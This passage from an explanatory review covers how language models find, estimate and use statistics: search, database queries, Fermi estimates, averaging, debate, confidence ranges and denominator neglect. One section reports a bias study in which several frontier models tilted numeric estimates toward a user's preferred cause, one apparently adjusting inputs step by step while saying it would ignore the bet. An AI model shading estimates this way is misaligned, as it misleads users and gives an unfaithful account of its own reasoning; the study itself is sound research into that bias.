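The comparison probably exaggerates how much the models overstate depression. Keough simulated equal numbers from every demographic group, which gives low-income patients more weight than they have in the population. However, even the simulated high-income patients scored 2.75 points too high on average. Interviewers also administered most of the survey, and people may admit to fewer symptoms in an interview than on a form. Comparing the models with a more recent survey that people completed themselves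 reduced the excess by roughly one point, but some remained in every group.

Keough's models filled in answers and were not asked what share of adults are depressed. A model might state that share correctly and still generate a population with more than twice as many cases. Anyone who estimated a base rate by counting simulated patients would carry the error into later calculations, including the Bayesian ones discussed below.

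### What search repairs

Search can fix many failures of recall. The best recent evidence concerns clinical rules, which, like statistics, go out of date and differ between countries. In July 2026, *AusClinBench* (2026) asked ten models about current Australian clinical policy. With live web search, every model scored between 84% and 95%. Search helped even when the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign, although the researchers had expected it to hurt there.

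The researchers could classify 153 of the wrong answers that models gave without search. Of these, 66% were old Australian rules, 22% were rules from another country and 12% were invented.

Chatbots have done worse when asked for a table of official statistics. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warn that chatbots often give plausible but incorrect figures. They asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of the G7 economies from 2018 to 2025 according to the latest IMF *World Economic Outlook*, a request for 56 numbers. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, gives the results but not the version of ChatGPT. Accuracy was 34% when the researchers repeated the request ten times in one conversation and 17% across ten separate conversations. It was 14% over five requests with the publication loaded. (These must be shares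 of individual figures, since 34% of ten tables is impossible.)

Surprisingly, loading the publication did not help. Five requests are too few to show that it did harm, but the result suggests that having the right document is not enough if the model has to find and copy dozens of numbers.

A second difficulty is that official figures change. In June 2025, the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) asked several chatbots for the United Kingdom's quarterly GDP growth in 1973. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives 4.9%, 0.2%, −0.9% and −0.4%. Gemini got all four right. Microsoft Copilot got them wrong on its first attempt and right on its second, and Perplexity gave a different answer each time.

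ChatGPT answered 5.0%, 0.1%, −0.9% and −0.4%. The ONS had revised its figures for the first two quarters, and both the old and new figures were online. ChatGPT was wrong only for those two quarters, so it may have found older official figures rather than made them up.

### The right database, the wrong row

Tebrake and colleagues recommend taking the statistic from an official database instead of having a language model produce it. In their system, also called StatGPT, the model turns the user's question into a query, and the database returns the number. They write that users get the exact published figure "every time". This prevents the model from inventing or miscopying a number, but the model can still write a query for the wrong statistic.

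*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured how often such queries go wrong. Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning mode off, wrote programs to answer 30 questions from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Necula ran each question three times under each condition and counted an answer as correct only if the number, unit, format and selection of data were all right.

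| What the model received | Correct | Wrong selection of data |
|---|---|---|
| Question and name of the dataset | 25 of 90 | 39 of 90 |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes | 46 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Also up to three attempts, with error messages | 69 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Also up to three attempts, without error messages | 69 of 90 | 3 of 90 |

The description of the codes almost eliminated wrong selections, such as the wrong age group or measure. Extra attempts mainly fixed programs that had visibly failed, and telling the model what had gone wrong did not increase the number of correct answers. Neither remedy catches a program that runs but returns a wrong answer. Even with three attempts, more than one in five of the programs that ran were wrong without any warning, most often in the unit or format of the result.

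Some failures in the first two rows, such as programs that printed output in the wrong format, had little to do with statistics. But Necula told the model which dataset to use, which an ordinary user's question would not do. Finding the right table can be hard. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) describes regional statistics with a separate table for each year, because municipalities change over time. Apart from the year, the tables can look almost identical to a search program, so it can easily retrieve the wrong one.

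Ambiguous definitions cause similar trouble. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) describes a chatbot that gave a government debt figure of 117.1. The IMF's figures were 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts certain financial assets. The chatbot's number matched neither, and a user who asked only for "debt" would also need to know which official figure to check it against.

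Choosing the wrong population can cause a larger error. Suppose 2 million people are unemployed in a country with 60 million residents, 30 million of whom are in the labour force. The unemployment rate is the unemployed share of the labour force, so it is 6.7%. A model that divided by the total population would get 3.3%, half the correct rate, even though both official figures it used were accurate.

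## Estimating a figure nobody has given: Fermi problems

When nobody has published the right denominator, a model has to make a Fermi estimate. The strongest current models multiply and divide well, so most of the error in their estimates probably comes from the numbers they choose. Asking the same model many times does little to remove that error.

### Breaking a question into parts

In *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) introduced RealFP, a collection of 928 Fermi problems from websites, quizzes and science olympiads. Annotators added a worked solution to each problem. For a school's weekly water use, the solution multiplies 516 students by 18 litres per student per day and by 7 days, which gives 65,016 litres. Multiplying by 5 days instead, because most schools close at weekends, gives 46,440 litres, but either answer would do for most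 purposes.

The same method could estimate the missing trip total in the invented e-scooter example. If 5% of the country's 60 million people ride e-scooters, and each rider makes about 13 trips a year, they make about 39 million trips. A second estimate, based on 110,000 e-scooters each making one trip a day, gives about 40 million. The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring if they rest on different guesses.

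Splitting a question up helps partly because errors can cancel. Suppose an estimate multiplies three quantities, and each guess is equally likely to be twice the true value or half of it. In a quarter of cases, all three errors go the same way and the product is off by a factor of eight. In the rest, two errors cancel and the product is off by only a factor of two. This works only if the errors are independent, so a model that guesses too high on everything gets no such benefit.

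### Scoring in orders of magnitude

A Fermi estimate needs a score that gives credit for being close. Kalyan and colleagues adapted the rule from science olympiads, where contestants lose a third of the marks for each order of magnitude by which they miss:

score = max(0, 1 − |log error| / 3)

The log error is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. An estimate six times too low has a log error of log₁₀(1/6) = −0.78, so its score is 1 − 0.78/3 = 0.74. An estimate ten times too high or too low scores 0.67, and one off by a factor of a thousand or more scores 0.

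A score as high as 0.74 can hide an important error. A model that put the number of e-scooter trips six times too low would calculate 18 injuries per 100,000 trips when the true rate is 3.

Language models did very badly on Fermi problems in 2021. T5, an early Google model fine-tuned on such problems, scored 0.21 when it had to answer from the question alone, slightly less than the 0.22 for answering "1,000" to every question. A simple statistical model did best, with 0.32, but was still off by about two orders of magnitude on average.

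T5 could also be right by accident. Asked how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, one version multiplied 10,000 airborne people by "10 stations in Europe". The result, 100,000, is close to the reference answer of 85,090 and scored 0.98. On another question, the same version used the right method but the wrong inputs. It divided the volume of a bucket by the volume of a jelly bean, but its bucket was over a hundred times too small, so it answered that ten jelly beans would fill the bucket, while the reference answer is about 5,600.

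In May 2026 a benchmark project called Sentinel gave the 557 RealFP test questions to a newer model and asked it to show its reasoning. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) reports an average score of 0.606 and a median of 0.737. Half of the estimates were therefore within a factor of about six of the reference answer. The average is lower because some answers missed by a factor of a thousand or more. Scores depended on the size of the correct answer:

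| Correct answer | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 53 | 0.391 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 156 | 0.671 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 146 | 0.659 |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 97 | 0.618 |
| Above 1 billion | 105 | 0.530 |

The number of steps in the reference solution made almost no difference to the score. Questions with at most two steps averaged 0.608, and those with five or more averaged 0.602. If multiplication were the main difficulty, questions with longer solutions would probably have scored lower.

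Sentinel describes the model only as "a frontier LLM", so the result can't be tied to any particular system. It also warns that some reference answers are wrong. In one physics question, the annotator used the wrong formula and the model's answer was correct. Other low scores come from ambiguous questions or mismatched units. The model is therefore probably somewhat better than 0.606 suggests, but someone would have to check the low-scoring answers to know by how much.

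### A year's concrete in the Grand Canyon

Sentinel has also written questions of its own with sources for each input. Sentinel (2026) asks what fraction of the Grand Canyon would be filled by all the concrete that people produce in a year. The reference solution starts from cement, the powder that binds concrete together, because the US Geological Survey publishes figures for it:

1. The world produces about 4.1 billion tonnes of cement a year.
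2. A cubic metre of concrete contains about 350 kg of cement, so this is enough for 11.7 billion cubic metres of concrete.
3. The canyon's volume is 4.17 trillion cubic metres, so the concrete would fill about 0.28% of it.

Sentinel again does not name the model that attempted this question. The model started directly with concrete and wrote that it had seen estimates of 4 to 5 billion tonnes a year. That is roughly the figure for cement, which makes up only about 15% of the mass of concrete, so the true figure for concrete is nearer 28 billion tonnes.

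| | Reference | Model (midpoint of its range) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of concrete | 28 billion tonnes | 4.2 billion tonnes |
| Volume of concrete | 11.7 billion m³ | 1.7 billion m³ |
| Volume of canyon | 4.17 trillion m³ | 3.8 trillion m³ |
| Share filled | 0.28% | 0.046% |

The model estimated the canyon's volume well, which looks like the harder part. It multiplied length, width and depth, cut the result by more than half to allow for the sloping sides, and came within 10% of the official volume. It also used a suitable density for concrete and divided correctly. But one wrong input made the final answer one-sixth of the correct figure, which would score 0.74 under the RealFP rule.

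The model tried to check its concrete figure by guessing that China produces 2 to 3 billion tonnes and the rest of the world another 2 to 3 billion, which seemed to confirm the total. But those guesses also look like cement figures, so the check probably repeated the original mistake. A better check would have used a different kind of fact, such as how much cement goes into concrete.

The model's stated uncertainty didn't help either. Its ranges for each input imply a 90% probability that the answer lies between about 0.02% and 0.09%, but the reference answer is about three times the top of that range. The ranges covered uncertainty about how much concrete people produce, but not the possibility that the estimate was based on a different material.

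### The pull toward middling magnitudes

The most detailed study of how these estimates go wrong, Fortuna and Bertalanič's *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), collected 2.51 million answers to 529 RealFP questions from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. None of the models could search, and the researchers turned reasoning modes off. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b, may still have reasoned a little because its reasoning can't be turned off completely.

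The prompts asked for the number before the reasoning, so these results describe direct answers, which a model's written explanation could not improve.

The models were right to the order of magnitude, meaning within a factor of about three, on 12% to 34% of questions. They were off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%. The table shows five of them:

| Model | Median error | Right to the order of magnitude | Off by more than 100 times |
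|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 760-fold | 12% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36-fold | 23% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25-fold | 24% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12-fold | 28% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9-fold | 34% | 30% |

Sentinel's unnamed model, which wrote out its reasoning, had a median error of about sixfold on nearly the same questions. That is better than any of these, but by less than one might expect from a frontier system. Faulty reference answers limit how well any model can score.

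All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. The typical model switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 2 million. According to the trend line that Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted to Qwen3-14B's errors, for example, that model's estimate would be about 14 times too high when the true answer is 1,000 and about 23 times too low when it is 10 billion. Errors on individual questions vary a great deal around this line.

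Some of this pattern is to be expected from anyone who is unsure. Someone with no idea how large a quantity is does best by guessing near the middle of the plausible range, which will be too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. Mistakes in the answer key could add to the pattern, because a correct estimate looks low when the reference figure is wrongly high.

The pull may be weaker in better models. On a second set of 500 questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition, it almost disappeared for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-27B, the two most accurate models on that set. Sentinel's model doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, because it scored higher on answers between 1 and 1,000 than on answers between a million and a billion.

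The pull toward the middle would distort very small and very large news figures most. National populations are mostly in the millions or tens of millions, where these models are least biased. But a model with this bias would overestimate a small risk, such as 3 in 100,000, and underestimate a government's total spending, which may be in the trillions.

### Why thirty answers are worth about one

Averaging many of a person's guesses cancels much of the error if some are too high and others too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no benefit from averaging thirty answers from the same model, because a model tends to make the same mistake each time.

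They divided the log error of each answer into three parts:

log error = overall bias + error on this question + error of this answer

A model's error on a question has three parts. The first is its overall bias, which is its average error across all questions. The second is how much its average error on that particular question differs from the overall bias. The third varies from one answer to the next, and it is the only part that averaging several answers to the same question reduces.

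Suppose the true figure is 1 million and a model, asked three times, answers 79 million, 100 million and 126 million. The base-10 log errors are about 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Averaging them gives 2.0, or an estimate of 100 million, which is still 100 times too high. Averaging cancels the small differences between the answers but leaves the large error they share.

For the typical model, the error on the question accounted for 90.6% of the variation in log error, and the error of the single answer for 9.4%. Averaging thirty answers divides the second share by thirty:

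0.906 + 0.094/30 = 0.909

Leaving aside overall bias, averaging the thirty answers therefore reduces the squared error only from 1 to 0.909. Averaging n answers with independent errors would reduce it to 1/n, and 1/1.1 = 0.909, so the thirty answers count as about 1.1 independent ones.

The average size of the error, which is easier to interpret than its square, fell by even less, 1.7% for the typical model and at most 5.4%. If each model's answers had been scattered evenly around the truth on every question, averaging thirty of them would have cut the error by 74% to 79%.

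Mistakes in the answer key could also look like shared error, because every answer to a question would be compared with the same wrong value. Of the 529 questions, the researchers flagged 29 on which the models agreed with one another but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. Four of these could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. But removing all 29 lowered the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so a faulty key is not the main explanation.

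Averaging does help when a model's answers to the same question vary widely. On 15 questions about how many objects are in a container, gpt-oss-20b's answers varied much more between attempts. Averaging thirty of them, which were worth about 4.5 independent answers, cut its error by 21.7%. The sample is small, but the result fits the arithmetic of averaging. Asking a model several times is useful mainly when its answers differ noticeably. Nearly identical answers show only that the model is consistent, and these models were often consistent while being wrong by a factor of 100.

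Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made four models' answers more varied but changed the error of a ten-answer average by only about 1%.

### Mixed teams and debate

Different models make somewhat different mistakes, so combining them can reduce error, but in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, choosing a good model mattered more. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than the average for teams made up of copies of each one. However, it did not clearly beat a team of copies of its best member. Of 4,928 possible mixtures, none was significantly better than a team consisting only of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model.

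The benefit is small because the models often err in the same direction on the same question. If several models confused concrete with cement, for instance, a vote among them would not help. Given the correlation between the models' errors, thirty answers from thirty different models would count as only about 1.7 independent ones. The models may have learned from similar text, or some questions may lead them to the same wrong assumption, but the study can't show which.

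The researchers also had the models debate in teams. Each member gave an estimate, read the others' answers and revised its own twice. In teams of five copies of one model, disagreement fell by 93%, but the error the members shared hardly changed. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five members settled on the same number on half or more of the questions. Debate reduced the average error by 2.1% compared with a single answer, and it took fifteen answers to do so.

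Even that small gain probably came from revising. In a second run, models that revised their estimates without seeing any others improved at least as much. They also ended up disagreeing more, so reading other answers was what brought the estimates together. A user who sees five copies of a model converge on a figure after discussion could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that the figure is right.

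A software fault affected this part of the study. In 22.5% of single-model teams, at least one answer was passed to another member with the wrong value, usually because the program misread scientific notation. Excluding those teams left the RealFP results almost unchanged. The fault affected nearly a third of the mixed teams, and the researchers draw no conclusion about debate between different models.

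### Several estimates in one reply

A method that takes less work is to ask for several estimates at once. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates in a single reply, each with a weight for how likely it was, and compared the weighted average with a single direct answer. The models, none of which could search, included gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

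Most of the questions asked for probabilities. Where a correct probability could be calculated, asking for five estimates raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error by about 1 percentage point and Qwen3-8B's by about 0.6, and slightly lowered gpt-6.1-sol's. In a later experiment by Jhang, asking for weights as well as five estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. The request itself caused the increase, since applying the weights to estimates the model had already given changed the errors by less than 0.1 points.

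One experiment did involve quantities, but it measured how much an irrelevant number swayed the estimate. Jhang showed models a random number that was either 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. A score of 0 means that the number had no effect on the estimate, and 1 means that the estimate moved in full proportion to it. Asking for five estimates made Qwen3-8B less susceptible, reducing its score from 0.95 to 0.34, but made gpt-oss-120b more susceptible, raising its score from 0.04 to 0.20.

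When a model gives five estimates in one reply, it writes each one with the previous ones in its context, so they are also not five separate attempts. In Jhang's printed example, gpt-6.1-sol gave a probability of 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%. The longer reply looks more careful, but its weighted average was 1.925%, practically the same as the direct answer.

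### Ranges that are too narrow

A rough estimate is less dangerous if it comes with an indication of its likely error. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested whether models can provide one, using FermiEval, a set of Science Olympiad questions whose answers are powers of ten. They asked three models that are now old (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model) for ranges that should contain the true answer 90%, 95% or 99% of the time. The models could reason briefly, in replies of under 256 tokens.

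When language models gave ranges meant to contain the answer 99% of the time, the ranges did so only about 65% of the time. Asking for higher confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90%, 59% when it was 95% and 64% when it was 99%. The model evidently didn't widen its ranges enough as the target rose.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with a technique called conformal prediction, which uses a model's past misses to decide how much to widen its future ranges. It works on powers of ten, so a range from 10⁵ to 10⁷ runs from 5 to 7:

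1. Take 500 questions with known answers and ask the model for a 99% range for each.
2. Record how far each true answer falls outside its range. If the range is 5 to 7 and the truth is 9, the miss is 2. If the truth is 6, it lies inside the range by 1, so the miss is −1.
3. Sort the 500 misses from smallest to largest and take the 496th. (99% of 501 is 495.99, which rounds up to 496.)
4. Widen every new range by that amount at both ends.

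If a new question is of the same kind as the first 500, its miss is equally likely to have any rank by size among the 501, so the chance that it is no larger than the 496th of the original 500 is at least 496/501, or just over 99%. This doesn't depend on how well the model understands its own uncertainty.

On 500 further questions, the corrected ranges contained the true value about as often as they should. They also did better on a score that penalises both width and misses, where lower is better. For 99% ranges, the score is the width in orders of magnitude plus 200 times the size of any miss. A range two orders wide that misses by one order scores 2 + 200 = 202, while a range ten orders wide that contains the true value scores 10. The correction reduced the average score for 99% ranges by 59%.

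A range can be right 99% of the time and still be useless. Suppose the 496th miss is six orders of magnitude. A range from 100,000 to 10 million would then stretch down to 0.1 and up to 10 trillion, and a person trying to judge a headline would learn nothing from it. The correction widens every range by the same factor, however accurate the model is on the subject. The guarantee is also an average over similar questions, so it doesn't carry over from school-competition questions to accident statistics unless somebody repeats the procedure with accident statistics.

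A quicker method was to read the probability that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each power of ten as the first token of its answer. Ranges built from these probabilities contained the true value 85% to 90% of the time. This suggests that the model had some information about its own uncertainty that was missing from the ranges it gave when asked. But the method needs access to the probabilities, which the other two companies did not provide in enough detail.

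Epstein and colleagues suggest that each answer a model gives reflects only part of its uncertainty. If so, asking repeatedly and combining the ends of the ranges should recover the full spread. But that spread may still not include the right answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that small models often repeat an estimate almost exactly, even when it is far from the truth.

### Good calculation and good inputs

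In one of Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, the models listed the quantities and a program multiplied them. The average error of teams drawn from five models grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude, or about 3.5-fold, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Errors should have fallen if arithmetic had been the main problem.

Earlier evidence showed that running unit conversions as code can prevent large errors when the input is correct and the formula is known. Here, the program multiplied the models' own guesses, right or wrong. A single overall guess tends to stay near a familiar size, but the product of several bad guesses can be almost any size. Giving the models a list of standard constants, such as the world's population and the density of water, made the estimates even worse. Most Fermi questions depend on more specific facts that no such list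 contains.

Breaking questions into parts may still help models. These models listed their quantities without reasoning first, and a model that can think about each one may do much better. A different prompt change, giving each team member its own estimation method, reduced the error by 4.6%, but the reduction was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of changes they had tried.

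Frontier models show how good the calculation can be when a question supplies the inputs. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics. A world expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less. Five models worked on them in October 2026 or shortly before, at their highest reasoning settings, and could write and run their own programs. The table shows how many of the 50 they solved:

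| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost under $3 each on average. The researchers at first marked several more of the answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

These problems are far harder than the Grand Canyon question, but they leave the model far fewer choices. One is to calculate how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. The problem gives the strength of the interaction, the refractive index, the speed of the axions and two possible masses. A model that applies the right physics to those numbers will get the right answer. The Grand Canyon question gives no numbers, so the model must decide which quantities it needs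 and estimate their values.

With web search, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. It reverses the task in the other problems: the solver sees a curve and must find an equation that could have produced it, which requires more guesswork about what the question means. Chandra and colleagues also observe that good physicists who find a problem too hard switch to a simpler one that is still worth solving, and that current agents are not good at this. Fermi estimation requires a similar skill when a chosen quantity turns out to be impossible to guess.

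The contrast shows that difficult calculation no longer holds back the best models. It does not show that they choose inputs badly, because GPT-6 Astra has advantages that Fortuna and Bertalanič's models lacked, including long reasoning, and might do much better on RealFP. A fair comparison would test the same frontier models on Fermi questions with carefully checked answers, with and without search.

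The best recent evidence on how frontier models choose inputs comes from a study of bias, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which asked models for nine unusual estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that they had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. In half the cases the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's median answer when no bet was mentioned, so a model unaffected by the bet would give an answer that favored the good cause half the time.

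Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side about 90% of the time. GPT-5.6's did so 58% of the time, the lowest rate for a frontier model. The prompt asked for the most accurate estimate possible, and Claude often stated in its reasoning that it would ignore the bet.

In one answer, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the total number of spots on giraffes, knowing that a good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. It began with 450 spots per giraffe and about 120,000 giraffes, which makes 54 million. It then tried 400 spots (48 million), 350 (41 million) and finally 300 (36 million). Each multiplication was about right. The model barely changed the number of giraffes, probably because there are published counts. It cut the number of spots per giraffe by a third, and few people could say whether 450 or 300 is more accurate.

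The bet is artificial, and most models recognised it as an attempt to influence them. Betley and colleagues also measured bias, not accuracy, so 36 million might be closer to the truth than 54 million. The Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings, and adding the instructions from Anthropic's own chat site often reduced the effect greatly. Still, a person who asks about e-scooter injuries may reveal which answer they hope for. If a model has to guess the number of trips per rider, that hope could affect the denominator, and the division that follows would still look sound.

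## Counts against rates: do models neglect the denominator?

A model that has the right total must also use it, which people often fail to do. In one experiment, people choose one of two trays and win a prize if they draw a red jelly bean from it without looking. The small tray has 1 red bean out of 10, and the large tray has 8 out of 100. The small tray offers the better chance, 10% against 8%, but many people choose the large one, apparently because it has more red beans. Psychologists call this denominator neglect or ratio bias.

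### How strong the effect is in people

Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, offered people $1 for each red bean they drew. When a small bowl had 1 red bean in 10, 61% preferred to draw from a large bowl with 9 in 100, and 40% preferred one with 7 in 100.

Some of these people may have been careless. *Innumeracy and incentives* (Dale, Rudski and colleagues, 2007) tested this by adding choices in which the large urn was the better bet. More than 160 students each made 300 choices between an urn of 10 marbles and an urn of 100, whose chances of winning differed by 1 to 3 percentage points. The students chose correctly 59% of the time when the small urn was better and 75.5% of the time when the large one was.

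Carelessness alone would make those two figures equal. The gap of 16.5 points therefore reflects a real preference for the larger number of winning marbles. But the students also chose wrongly about a quarter of the time when the bias favoured the right answer, so experiments that offer only the first kind of choice overstate it. Paying students for each red marble reduced their errors but not the bias. (The payment was tiny. Choosing perfectly instead of at random would have earned them about 30 cents.)

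The size of the bias also depends on the task. Stone, Parker and Townsend (2018), in *Distinguishing the Ratio Bias from Unsystematic Error*, found a weaker bias with lottery tickets than with balls drawn from a bin, and a weaker one when people could see a physical display of the numbers. Neither change reduced random error.

Similar effects appear outside games of chance. *Ratio Bias and Policy Preferences* (Pedersen, 2016) describes an experiment by Yamagishi in which people rated cancer as riskier when it killed "1,286 out of 10,000 people" than when it killed "24.14 out of 100 people", although the second risk is nearly twice as large. In Pedersen's own survey of about 1,000 Danes, some read that 8 in every 100 young people did not complete an education, and others read the equivalent, 5,600 out of 70,000. Such differences in wording had large effects on which policies people supported,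 even among those who were good with numbers.

### Language models and the two trays

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave a version of the tray task to six language models. They were studying whether models can stand in for survey respondents, so each model played 2,058 real Americans in turn. The prompt contained a person's earlier survey answers and told the model to answer as that person. The models answered once, and the researchers did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often the people and the models chose the large tray:

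| | Chose the large tray |
|---|---|
| Human respondents | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% |

Zhang and Ma write that none of the models showed denominator neglect, though they may mean none except DeepSeek V4-Flash, the only one they mark elsewhere as reproducing the human effect. Neither reading fits the figures well. They seem to have counted a model as showing neglect only if it resembled the human sample, in which a sizeable minority chose the large tray. Qwen 2.5 Max and Gemma-4-31B chose the large tray far more often than people did, so they would not have counted. If the large tray was the worse bet, as it is in the standard task, these two models showed the strongest neglect.

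The role-playing makes this hard to interpret, because a model that knows the right answer might still choose the large tray if it expects an ordinary person to do so. But Qwen 2.5 Max and Gemma-4-31B did not always imitate human mistakes. In another task about probability, both always made the choice most likely to win, which only about a third of people did. DeepSeek V4-Flash's 43% is close to the human figure, but that doesn't show that it identified which people would choose the large tray. Across all the tasks, the models' answers were mostly only weakly correlated with those of the people they were playing.

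The near-zero scores are not very reassuring either, because the tray task is famous and a model may have learned the answer along with the question. The task also gives both totals and asks explicitly about chances, whereas someone who reads that e-scooters injured 1,200 people gets neither the total nor a hint that it matters.

### Five reports among 40 people or 1,000

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, used a less familiar task. In July 2026 they told each model that it was taking part in a study with 40, 200 or 1,000 participants. In each round, a participant could keep a credit or give it to a partner, who would receive three. Before deciding, the model read that 1, 5 or 25 participants had reported its partner for keeping credits in earlier rounds. In some prompts there was no report.

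In one version the report gave only a count, such as 5 participants, and the size of the study appeared earlier in the prompt. In the other version it read "5 of the 1000 participants (0.5%)". Five reports are 12.5% of a group of 40 but only 0.5% of a group of 1,000, so a model that judges its partner by the share of participants should be more generous in the larger group. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4-Flash, in reasoning mode, gave its credit away:

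| What the model read about its partner | 40 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Count version: no report | 67% | 88% |
| Count version: 5 reports | 17% | 17% |
| Percentage version: no report | 83% | 58% |
| Percentage version: 5 reports | 30% | 79% |

When the model was given only a count, it punished a partner with five reports equally in groups of 40 and 200 people. When it was given the percentage, it was much more forgiving in the larger group. It also behaved similarly whenever the percentage was the same. At 12.5%, it gave 30% of the time after 5 reports among 40 people and 33% of the time after 25 among 200.

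Each figure rests on about 24 decisions, so it could easily be off by 15 or 20 points. The size of the group also affects what the model does when there is no report, so the comparison has to include those rows. In the count version, five reports lowered giving by 50 points in the small group and by about 70 in the large one. In the percentage version, they lowered it by 53 points in the small group and raised it by 21 in the large one.

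Wu and Xiao tested for this difference across all the combinations at once with a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds that a model keeps its credit:

log-odds of keeping = a + b·R + c·R·log k + d·log N + e·R·log N

Here k is the number of reports, N is the number of participants, and R is 1 if there is any report and 0 otherwise. The term with d allows for changes in behaviour unrelated to reports. The interaction term, with coefficient e, measures whether reports matter less in a larger group. If a model uses only the count, e should be zero. If it uses the share k/N, e should be about −c, because log(k/N) = log k − log N.

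For DeepSeek V4-Flash with percentages, c was 0.66 and e was −0.82 (95% confidence interval [CI] −1.27 to −0.38). These values are consistent with the model using the share. With counts, e was 0.41 (95% CI −0.08 to 0.90), so any effect of group size was probably in the opposite direction.

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 also showed no detectable effect of group size when they saw only counts. These three responded to the number of reports, whereas DeepSeek reacted mainly to whether there was any report. Gemini gave its credit 88% of the time after one report, 33% after five and 17% after 25.

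The interaction test reveals little about Gemini, because Gemini always gave when there was no report, and the interval for e runs from −1.47 to 1.62. Wu and Xiao learned more from a simpler test they had planned in advance, which used only the decisions with reports. They estimated the effect of group size at between −0.17 and 0.33. The effect would have been about −1.09 if Gemini had been using the share.

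Only DeepSeek V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 received the full set of percentage prompts. Claude used the percentage as a threshold. After 5 reports, it gave every time in both the group of 40 (12.5%) and the group of 1,000 (0.5%). After 25 reports, it always gave in the group of 1,000 (2.5%) but never in the group of 40 (62.5%).

The exact rates will probably change. Wu and Xiao found that the share of decisions in which a model gave without any report rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days, under the same model name. One version of a model responded strongly to percentages and another did not. The lack of response to group size when figures were given as counts was more stable across versions.

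### Was the population the right denominator?

Ignoring the number of participants is not clearly a mistake in this game, because most people in a study of 1,000 will never have met the partner and could not have reported anything. The useful denominator is the number of people the partner has played with (the population at risk), which the prompt does not give.

The scenario is also flawed, because the prompt places the decision in round 3 of 5, with one partner per round. Taken literally, this means only two people could have had a bad experience with this partner, so a careful model might distrust a claim of 25 reports or ignore the arithmetic altogether.

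These objections make it hard to call the count-based answers wrong, but they don't explain why DeepSeek V4-Flash behaved so differently in the two versions. The model could have calculated the percentage from the rest of the prompt, so stating it should have made little difference, whether or not the share of participants is relevant.

Part of the difference could still come from the wording. Wu and Xiao used milder reports in the count version, to keep the models from always giving or always keeping. They did, however, run a smaller comparison with nearly identical sentences, which also included DeepSeek V4-Flash with reasoning mode off. In both of the sentences below, 1,000 people were taking part:

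| How often the model gave | No report | "3 participants" | "3 of the 1000 participants (0.3%)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, reasoning off | 100% | 25% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, reasoning on | 92% | 0% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% | 4% |

The effect on DeepSeek persists with the closer match, so milder wording can't be the main cause. But stating the percentage had little effect on GPT-5.5 or Gemini, which both kept their credit most of the time even when told that only 0.3% of participants had complained.

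### Can models divide without doing so?

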